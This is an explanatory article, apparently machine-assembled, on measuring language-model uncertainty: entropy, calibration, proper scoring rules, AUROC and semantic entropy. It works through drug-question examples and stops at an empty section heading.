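# Measuring language-model uncertainty: one answer per question versus several answers at once

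## Background: answers, probabilities and kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification for language models is the study of how to express, as a number, how far to trust a model's answers. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and it produces false answers as fluently as true ones. With a number attached to each answer, a reader or another program can decide whether to accept the answer, check it or discard it. Researchers developed most methods for producing these numbers on questions that have exactly one right answer and that the model answers once. The numbers mean something different if a question has several right answers, as many do, or if the model lists several answers in a single response.

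### How a model comes to an answer

A language model builds text out of tokens, which are short groups of letters. Dobriban's *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of "encoded", which splits into "en", "code" and "d". At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the question and the text so far. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is very different from ordinary classification, where a model outputs one distribution over a fixed list of labels. A language model outputs a new distribution at each position, and its possible answers are too many to list.

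The probability of a whole string still follows from simple multiplication. For a question x and an answer of three tokens,

P(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

Suppose "ibuprofen" splits into three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.98 and 0.99. Multiplying them gives the whole string a probability of about 0.58. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first token, because once the word has begun there is only one sensible way to finish it. Since no token's probability is greater than one, adding tokens can never raise an answer's probability, even if the answer is true.

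A language model assigns probabilities to particular wordings. "Acetaminophen" and "It's acetaminophen" are different strings with different probabilities, but for most purposes they are the same answer. A semantic class is a group of differently worded answers that mean the same thing in the context of the question, and the probabilities of all the classes for one question make up the answer distribution, p. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its strings. There are far too many strings to add up, so researchers ask the model the question many times and count how often each class appears.

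How much the answers vary depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 would change the probabilities of three single-token answers from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), and the same question normally gets the same answer every time. Dobriban notes that this makes the output deterministic but no more correct.

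*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two questions and 20 sampled answers to each. The first question asks for the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 of the 20 answers correctly say acetaminophen (also called paracetamol). The second asks for an over-the-counter drug to take for a headache. Again 18 answers are correct, but 6 of them say acetaminophen and 12 say ibuprofen.

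A common way to turn such samples into a confidence is to take the share that agree with the answer being judged. Acetaminophen gets 18/20 = 0.9 on the Tylenol question and 6/20 = 0.3 on the headache question, where ibuprofen would have scored 0.6. The model is right equally often on both questions, but neither headache score reflects that. Wang and colleagues found this problem more widely in models released in 2024, where confidence from most methods fell as the number of right answers to a question grew, while accuracy rose. A share estimated from only 20 answers is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.10 when the share is 0.3.

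### Entropy

The usual summary of how spread out a distribution is goes by the name of entropy. For an answer distribution p over classes c,

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at log K, when K classes share it equally. If the two wrong answers to each of Wang and colleagues' questions agree, the Tylenol shares are 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. The headache shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives 1.30 bits. The headache question has nearly three times the entropy, although the model is right equally often on both.

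Entropy can also be nearly the same for a near-certain prediction and a toss-up. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, give examples with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. In one, a single token has probability 0.95 and the other 49,999 share the remaining 0.05. In another, two tokens have probability 0.5 each. The tie has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The near-certain case works out to about 1.07 bits, because the 49,999 unlikely tokens together contribute almost 1 bit. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore also track q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the chosen token. It is 0.0475 for the near-certain token and 0.25 for the tie.

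### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty can come from randomness in the world or from a lack of knowledge. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric, from the Latin for dice, and the second epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge (*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, 2025).

If a coin is known to be fair, the best prediction for the next flip is a 0.5 probability of heads, which has an entropy of 1 bit, and no amount of study will improve it. A second coin comes from a workshop that makes two kinds in equal numbers, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The best prediction for its first flip is also 0.5, with the same entropy, but a dozen flips will nearly always show which kind it is, and the entropy of the next flip then drops to about 0.47 bits. The uncertainty that the flips remove is epistemic, and the uncertainty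 that remains is aleatoric. A stated probability of 0.5 for one flip cannot distinguish the two coins, but a prediction for two flips together can.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard introduction, describes a learner watching flips of a fair coin. Its epistemic uncertainty vanishes as it sees more data, until it is fully aware that the outcome is pure chance. But someone who measured the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict the landing better than chance, so some of the uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation.

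For a given question, p is the language model's distribution over answers and p* is the true distribution. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in p*, which remains even if the model learns p* perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between p and p*, which better knowledge would close. On the Tylenol question, p* puts all the probability on acetaminophen, so any spread in the model's answers is epistemic. On the headache question, p* is spread over several drugs. Kang and colleagues give this case, where several responses are equally valid, as a typical source of aleatoric uncertainty in language.

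p* is somewhat awkward to define. Unlike a coin's long-run frequency of heads, the frequency with which "ibuprofen" is the true answer to a request for a headache drug depends on whose answers one counts, say pharmacists' or those of people writing on the internet. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and call the "true distribution" of data an ill-defined concept, since nobody has it outside simulations. They ask researchers to name the reference distribution they are judging against. The set of right answers to the headache question is much better defined than the exact weight p* gives to each.

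### How to grade a confidence

Since p* is unavailable, researchers usually grade confidences against whether each answer was right. Several ways of grading are common, and they reward different things.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies of being right. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, uses the weather: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. The most widespread measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the fraction right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it:

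ECE = Σ (predictions in bin / all predictions) × |fraction right − average confidence|.

Pavlovic works this out for nine predictions of "cat", "dog" or "toad" and five equally wide bins, of which the lowest two stay empty.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

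The weighted average is 0.104, where perfect calibration would give zero. This result depends heavily on the choice of bins. With ten bins instead of five, the same nine predictions give 0.18, or 0.24 if a prediction of exactly 0.70 goes into the bin above 0.7 rather than the one below. Nine predictions are only a toy example, but sensitivity to bins is also one of the most common complaints about ECE on real data.

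Worse, a useless model can have an ECE of zero. If 7 out of 10 pictures show cats, a model that always outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, even though its output doesn't depend on the picture. Ferrer and Ramos conclude from cases like this that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose a system during development, and proper scoring rules should be used to evaluate it.

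A scoring rule takes a stated probability and an outcome and returns a penalty. It is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other statement does worse. The best-known example is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is here just the stated probability of a single event and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected penalty is

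q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is zero only at p = q, so the average penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this property so that no agent can gain by misreporting what it expects. For q = 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while an overconfident 0.9 gives 0.25. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not proper. Under it, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while falsely claiming certainty (p = 1) gives only 0.30.

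The Brier score also penalizes the model that always outputs "cat", which scores 0.21. Another model gets the same 7 pictures out of 10 right but assigns 0.9 to its right answers and 0.1 to its wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.1, but its Brier score is better, at 0.01. With more than two classes, the Brier score sums the squared differences over all of them. Ferrer and Ramos then divide by the number of classes, but not everyone does, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. The other common strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what happened. It is infinite if that probability was zero, whereas the Brier score is bounded and penalizes extreme mistakes less.

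Much of the work on language models reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as its main result instead of either of these. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

AUROC is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct one has the higher confidence. For example, a model might give two correct answers, acetaminophen for Tylenol at 0.9 and acetaminophen for a headache at 0.3, and two wrong answers to other questions, at 0.5 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher confidence in every pair except the headache answer at 0.3 and the wrong answer at 0.5. That is three of four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, halving all four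 would leave it at 0.75, however much that worsened the calibration. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that answers given at 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

### Asking many times and asking for many

All the counts above come from repeated sampling, in which the model answers the same question several times independently, one answer per response. Each answer is a draw from the same distribution p, so shares such as 6/20 estimate its probabilities. In joint generation, the model produces several distinct answers within one response, and each answer can depend on the ones before it. A model that has just listed acetaminophen will normally name a different drug next, so a list of three drugs contains each of them once, and counting them gives no information about p. The two procedures also give different results when the task is only to produce random numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026),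 in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, for 1,000 samples from each of 15 named distributions, either in one response or in 1,000 separate requests. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models failed the statistical test on every distribution. In a single response, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best on 40%, probably because a model that can see its earlier numbers can correct for them. However, numbers generated this way are not independent. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) examined one sequence in which the values repeated every 10 samples.

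## Why uncertainty is treated as a choice among answers

Repeated sampling produces strings, but most methods for measuring uncertainty expect either numbers or a finite list of labels, as *probly* (2026) points out in describing a software library for such methods. Researchers usually turn the strings into labels by grouping them by meaning. Each question then works like a multiple-choice question whose options the model has written, so existing classification tools apply. This approach suits questions with one right answer. It fits less well when several answers are right, and worse still when one response contains several answers.

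### From strings to classes

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, start from a contrast with image recognition. Labels for images exclude one another, so an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", on the other hand, are two outputs with one meaning. They therefore work with the probability of a semantic class c, which in symbols is

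p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all strings s with meaning c.

Grouping strings by meaning requires "means the same as" to be an equivalence relation. Every string must match itself, the order of comparison must not matter, and if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Each string then belongs to exactly one class, so the class probabilities sum to one.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The three strings have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Grouping the two versions of Paris leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of only 0.47 bits. (Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.94 and 0.33.)

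In practice, researchers estimate this sum from a few sampled answers and use a smaller language model to identify which ones imply each other. They can compute the sum exactly only if they fix the answers and their wordings in advance. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for yes-or-no questions by adding up the probabilities of the listed wordings of each answer and rescaling the two totals to sum to one. If the wordings of "yes" total 0.3 and those of "no" total 0.1, the rescaled probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, even though the model would write something else 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that the result depends on the chosen wordings and is not the model's unrestricted belief. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) instead uses multiple-choice questions to remove the variation of open-ended text.

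With a distribution over classes in hand, one can read off the probability of the top class as a confidence, or compute the entropy. The entropy of p over semantic classes is the semantic entropy. A further tool needs several models, which together form an ensemble. If p̄ is the average of their answer distributions, their disagreement is

I = H(p̄) − average of the models' own entropies.

Suppose one model always answers ibuprofen and another always answers acetaminophen. Their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, and each model's own entropy is zero, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both models instead gave each drug a probability of 0.5, the average would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero. Kuhn and colleagues did not use an ensemble because training several large models is expensive. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, avoided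 this cost by combining three existing models from different developers.

### Two ways to split the total

Classification also provides a formula for splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The two versions in use assign the same quantities to different parts.

Both rest on cross-entropy. If outcomes follow a distribution a and a forecaster states b, the average logarithmic penalty is CE(a, b) = −Σ a(c) log b(c). The lowest possible penalty is the entropy H(a), which the forecaster gets by stating a itself. The excess over this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(a‖b) = Σ a(c) log [a(c)/b(c)], which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Hence

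CE(a, b) = H(a) + KL(a‖b).

Tomov and colleagues put the true distribution first and the model's second:

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p).

H(p\*) is the aleatoric uncertainty and KL(p\*‖p) is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the true distribution for the headache question assigns ibuprofen and acetaminophen 0.5 each, while the model assigns them 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 for a wrong answer. The total uncertainty is 1.24 bits, made up of 1 bit of aleatoric and 0.24 bits of epistemic uncertainty. On the Tylenol question, where the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9, the aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is −log 0.9, or 0.15 bits.

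The other version does without p\*. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, use a posterior over models, which states how probable each possible setting of the model's parameters is, given the training data. If p̃ is the answer distribution of a model drawn from this posterior, then

E[CE(p, p̃)] = H(p) + E[KL(p‖p̃)],

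where E is the average over such draws. Aichberger and colleagues call H(p) aleatoric and the average divergence epistemic. For the Tylenol question, H(p) is 0.47 bits. Suppose the posterior were split evenly between the model at hand and one that gives each of the two answers 0.5. The divergence would be zero for one and 0.53 bits for the other, so the epistemic part would be 0.27 bits. Real posteriors cover models with billions of parameters, which makes this term very hard to estimate, and most work reports only H(p).

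In the version with p\*, therefore, none of the uncertainty about the Tylenol question is aleatoric, whereas most of it is in the version with a posterior. A paper that reports "aleatoric semantic uncertainty" has often measured semantic entropy, which is the spread in the model's answers, whatever its cause.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, adopt the posterior version and give this example. Asked for a way to measure the Hubble constant (the rate at which the universe expands), a reliable model may name the distance ladder in one answer and gravitational lensing in another. Both are valid, so the variation between them counts as aleatoric uncertainty. An unreliable model may suggest tracking the color of moonlight reflected off asteroids, which is nonsense and a sign of epistemic uncertainty. But an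 even split between the two valid methods has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between a valid method and the moonlight method, so H(p) alone cannot distinguish the two cases. It works as a measure of epistemic uncertainty if p\* has no spread of its own, and the usual tests of uncertainty methods meet this condition by using questions with one right answer.

### The usual test

The test has five steps:

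1. Take a question with one reference answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack (insulin).
2. Have the model generate one answer.
3. Compute an uncertainty score, often from further sampled answers.
4. Grade the answer as right or wrong against the reference.
5. Repeat this for many questions and compute the AUROC, counting low uncertainty as high confidence.

Kuhn and colleagues ran this test with OPT, a language model from 2022, on about 8,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. The model got 50.6% of them right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the distinct meanings among ten samples reached 0.79. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a given passage, the figures were 0.77 and 0.66 respectively. OPT is now obsolete, but the test is still in use. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi,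 Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the protocols of 14 papers published since 2020, 11 of which used question answering.

This evaluation is popular because short reference answers make outputs easy to label, whereas judging a summary usually takes a person. AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so researchers can compare an entropy in bits with a probability or any other number. Kuhn and colleagues also argued that the Brier score was infeasible because it would require the total probability of every wording of the right answer. That argument is weaker than it looks, since the share of sampled answers that match the right answer in meaning gives a rough estimate of this probability.

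The test also resembles the practical decision of whether to answer or abstain. But abstaining requires a threshold, and AUROC doesn't depend on which threshold is chosen. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 500 labeled questions to choose thresholds that should catch a given share of wrong answers, then checked the share caught on 1,000 new TriviaQA questions. With Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, thresholds chosen on other TriviaQA questions missed their targets by an average of 3.5 percentage points, both for semantic entropy and for asking the model whether its answer was true. With thresholds chosen on math problems, the miss was 7.3 points for semantic entropy and 25.5 for asking the model.

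### How grading errors change the ranking

Everything in the test depends on the grades, and a program usually assigns them. If it makes mistakes at random, the damage is limited. When right and wrong answers are equally common and the program flips a fraction e of the labels, the formula that Ielanskyi and colleagues derive gives

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2e) + e.

With 10% of the labels flipped, a method with a true AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.78 and one with a true AUROC of 0.75 scores 0.70, so their order stays the same.

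*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that systematic grading mistakes related to answer length can reverse the ranking of uncertainty scores. Many studies graded answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It is usually calculated as twice the number of words that the answer and reference share in the same order, divided by their combined length. If the reference is "acetaminophen", the answer "acetaminophen" scores 1, but "The active ingredient in Tylenol is acetaminophen" scores 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues required more than 0.3, so their rule would count this correct sentence as wrong. (They found their results robust to other criteria, but those they name, exact matching and another ROUGE score, also compare words.) An uncertainty score based on the probability of the whole string also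 rises with every added token. Long answers therefore tend to receive both low grades and high uncertainty, which makes the uncertainty score look better at detecting errors than it is.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on four datasets and four models, changing only the grader. Answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under overlap-based grading, but it came last when another language model judged the answers. The judge model also agreed with people much more closely than word overlap did. On 450 answers that four people had graded, its Cohen's kappa with each person was between 0.80 and 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The people agreed with one another at 0.83 to 0.86, while ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 reached about 0.2. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found that every method it tested performed much worse when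 a judge model replaced word overlap.

Verdicts from judge models vary with the prompt, the choice of judge and chance, so a researcher can still pick a grader that favors a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues tried this deliberately. When they averaged over several judges, perplexity (a score based on the average token probability) was among the best three of their methods in 12.5% of cases. Picking the most favorable grader raised this to 44%, and raised the figure for semantic entropy from 12.5% to 33%. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it.

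This averaging doesn't help if the judge's instructions rule out the answers one wants to study. For questions with a single answer, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) instructs the judge to mark a response that offers several candidates, in the form "X or Y", as incorrect unless every candidate is correct. For the diabetes question, "insulin or cortisol" is therefore marked incorrect, just as "cortisol" is. The rule is sensible for these questions, because otherwise a model could be marked correct by listing every hormone. Santilli and colleagues warn of the same loophole in the version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the reference words appear. *Why Don't You Know?* uses different instructions for questions with several right answers.

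### What the framing assumes

The framing and its test together rest on four assumptions. Some still hold when a question has several right answers, as long as the model gives one answer at a time.

| Assumption | Several right answers, one per response | Several answers in one response |
|---|---|---|
| A response contains one answer | Holds | Fails |
| Classes exclude one another | Holds for what the model says, fails for what is right | Fails for both |
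| A known relation sorts responses by meaning | Holds about as well as for other questions | Applies only after splitting the response into answers |
| A response is either right or wrong | Holds, but no longer reveals the gap between p and p\* | Fails, since a list can be partly right |

Exclusiveness is the easiest of these to misread, because answers that exclude each other as responses can still both be correct. A model that gives one answer per response can't give both ibuprofen and acetaminophen, so the probabilities that it gives each one can sum to one. But both drugs can be correct, and their inclusion probabilities might be 0.95 each, which no distribution that sums to one can contain. The distinction doesn't matter for the capital of France, because only one city can be correct, so the share of sampled answers that are Paris can also serve as an estimate of the probability that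 Paris is correct.

Answers may also overlap in meaning. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) points out that correct answers to an open question can imply or refine one another. "A painkiller", "ibuprofen" and "200 mg of ibuprofen" fall into three classes if answers must imply each other to count as the same, although anyone who gives the last has also given the other two. This can happen with single-answer questions too, as when one answer gives a year and another the exact date. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sorts uncertainty methods by how they relate responses to one another. According to that paper, clustering makes the strongest assumption, which is that responses divide into separate classes of matching answers. The programs that do the matching are good but imperfect. When Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 of their model's answers by hand, their program was right 92.7% of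 the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

Binary grading still works for the headache question, since ibuprofen is right and an antibiotic is wrong, but it no longer measures whether the model knows the distribution of answers. A model that says ibuprofen every time gets full marks, but if p\* gives half its weight to acetaminophen, the KL divergence from p\* to p is infinite. Tomov and colleagues conclude that correctness has to be described for the whole distribution once several answers are valid. That follows if the aim is to measure epistemic uncertainty as they define it, but someone who only wants one safe drug for a headache doesn't need the whole distribution.

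Classification could be extended to joint generation by treating every possible list as a separate class, but this would ignore overlap between lists. Ten candidate drugs would give 1,024 classes, counting the empty list. A list of ibuprofen and acetaminophen would be as different from the same list plus aspirin as from a list of three antibiotics, and a model that varied only the last item would appear very uncertain. Tomov and colleagues do not take this approach. They follow earlier work in treating uncertainty as classification, and they state that generating multiple responses simultaneously would "require a different framework".

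### Starting from the use of an answer

A more general framework already existed. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, begin with what a response is for. They assume a function S(y′, y) that scores how useful the response y′ would be if y were a correct response. Turning this score around gives a loss r(y′, y), which is low when y′ would serve well. The model's own distribution supplies the hypothetical correct responses, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any candidate response can achieve:

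R = min over y′ of E[r(y′, y)], with y drawn from the model.

Statisticians call this the Bayes risk. To estimate it, one samples responses, computes each candidate's average loss against them, and takes the smallest average.

A loss based on semantic equivalence is one choice among many. If the loss is 0 when two responses mean the same and 1 otherwise, the best candidate belongs to the most probable class, and R is one minus the probability of that class. For the headache question, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, R is 0.4. If the model may instead state a distribution over classes and is scored with the logarithmic penalty, R is the semantic entropy. For numerical answers with squared error, R is the variance.

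Wang and Holmes argue for the wider choice with a case in which semantic classes mislead. A model always gives the same answer but supports it with a different fact each time, so few of its responses imply one another. If it picks among five facts equally often, the semantic entropy is log 5, or 2.32 bits, the same as if it gave five different answers equally often. A loss that compares only the final answers gives an uncertainty of zero.

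The approach can also check calibration without grading answers as right or wrong. An evaluator groups questions by the model's expected loss and compares it with the average loss against real reference responses. If a translation system's expected loss is 0.2 on a group of sentences, its actual losses on that group should average 0.2. When the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for anything else, this comparison becomes the ordinary expected calibration error. The approach likewise defines epistemic uncertainty as the amount by which further information would lower the expected loss.

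The measured uncertainty depends on the choice of S. If ibuprofen and acetaminophen count as interchangeable for a headache, the uncertainty in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which seems about right for a model that gives a wrong answer 10% of the time. But setting S this way requires knowing that both drugs work, and a user who knew that would have little need to ask. The method also doesn't check whether the model's distribution is accurate. A model that repeats the same mistake in every sample has an expected loss of zero, and Wang and Holmes caution that simpler scores may do better when a model is badly miscalibrated.

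Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, apply the same principle to several kinds of output. A program converts each response into a form suited to the task, such as a single label, a set of answers or a point that represents the meaning of a translation. Two lists of drugs can then be close without being identical. The program can assemble the best output from parts of several responses, so it need not match any response the model gave. The researchers drew 20 responses per question from each of four models in the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. For four of the five kinds of output, the expected loss predicted the quality of the result better than semantic entropy and the other methods they compared. For single-answer questions, which the existing methods were designed for, it performed only about as well as those methods.

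## Semantic entropy: sampling, grouping and scoring answers

Semantic entropy is the best-known uncertainty measure built on the classification framing, and most later methods either modify it or use it as a baseline. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers, grouping the ones that mean the same thing, and calculating an entropy from the groups. Each step introduces errors, and researchers have proposed fixes for most of them.

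### Sampling and grouping

Kuhn and colleagues asked the model the same question M times and kept every answer. They mostly used M = 10 because, in trials with up to 20 samples, using more than 10 brought no significant improvement. A temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both of their datasets. Lower temperatures produced too little variety, and higher ones produced worse answers.

The temperature also changes the quantity that the samples estimate. If three single-token answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, which most of this literature uses, and equals 1.44 bits.) Entropies from papers that used different sampling temperatures are therefore not comparable.

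Kuhn and colleagues group the answers using a textual entailment classifier, which takes two texts and outputs whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They use DeBERTa-large, which has a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than the models that generated the answers. They put the question before each answer because "Paris" alone doesn't show that the question was about capitals. Two answers count as equivalent only if each implies the other.

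The grouping algorithm is greedy, meaning that it never revises an earlier decision:

1. The first answer starts a class.
2. The program compares the next answer with the first member of each existing class, in both directions.
3. If both directions come out as entailment, the answer joins that class. If no class matches, it starts a new one.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until every answer has a class.

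Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each class greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, but if they fall into two classes, the program needs at most 37 comparisons.

### From groups to a number

The simplest estimate of a class's probability is its share of the samples. If the two wrong answers to each question are treated as one class, the entropy is 0.33 nats for the Tylenol question (shares of 0.9 and 0.1) and 0.90 nats for the headache question (shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1). If the two wrong answers were separate classes, the entropies would be 0.39 and 0.97 nats.

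In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues call this count-based version discrete semantic entropy. They needed it for GPT-4, which at the time gave users text but no probabilities.

When probabilities are available, one can weight the answers by them. The likelihood-weighted version adds up the probabilities of the sampled strings in each class and divides by the total for all classes:

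P(c) = Σ p(s | x) over sampled strings s in class c / Σ p(s | x) over all sampled strings.

*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which counting samples and weighting them by likelihood give different entropies. The question asks whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The five sampled answers are "george vi", with probability 0.4, and "george VI", "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii", with probability 0.1 each. The two spellings of George VI form one class, and each other answer forms its own. Counting gives the George VI class 2/5 and the other three 1/5 each, for an entropy of 1.33 nats. Weighting by likelihood gives it 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the others 0.125 each, for an entropy of 1.07 nats.

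Farquhar and colleagues also adjust for length by replacing each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. "Ibuprofen", with token probabilities of 0.6, 0.98 and 0.99, then scores 0.83 instead of 0.58. This keeps answers from looking improbable just because they are long, but the adjusted numbers are no longer probabilities and can add up to more than one, so they must be divided by their total.

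The choice between counting and weighting seems to matter little in practice. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared the class distributions the two methods produce in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* and found a KL divergence nearly always well below 0.01.

The original 2023 formula averages −log P(c) over the observed classes, giving every class equal weight, however rare it is. For shares of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.20 nats, whereas weighting by probability gives 0.33. Aichberger and colleagues called the original estimator improper and replaced it with one that weights each class by its probability, as the 2024 paper also does. With OPT-30B, the change raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of about 800 questions with whole-sentence answers, it rose from 0.438, which is worse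 than chance, to 0.864. All these figures depend on grading by word overlap, so their exact size is somewhat doubtful.

### The results that made the method known

In the first tests, grouping answers by meaning helped only a little. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.80 for a length-adjusted entropy over ungrouped strings. On CoQA, the scores were 0.77 and 0.75. The method works because the model's answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. Ten answers to a TriviaQA question contained 1.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong.

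The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, reached a much wider audience. Farquhar and colleagues focused on what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one run and KRAS G12D (wrong) on the next.

The researchers tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, using 400 test questions from each set. For every question, they sampled ten one-sentence answers at temperature 1 to measure uncertainty and one at temperature 0.1 to grade. GPT-3.5 did the entailment checks. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had the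 passages.

| Method | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Length-adjusted entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

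The study also extended the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and the researchers labeled 150 claims from them as true or false. They scored each claim separately because whole paragraphs sampled from the model might cover different topics, such as a person's family in one and their career in the next. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the researchers computed the semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim. Averaged over a claim's questions, this score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

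Semantic entropy cannot detect errors that the model makes every time. In one of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues' examples, Falcon-40B was asked which author created Sergeant Cuff, a detective in a novel by Wilkie Collins. All its samples meant the same thing, that the author was Charles Dickens, so the semantic entropy was zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such cases.

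### What later comparisons found

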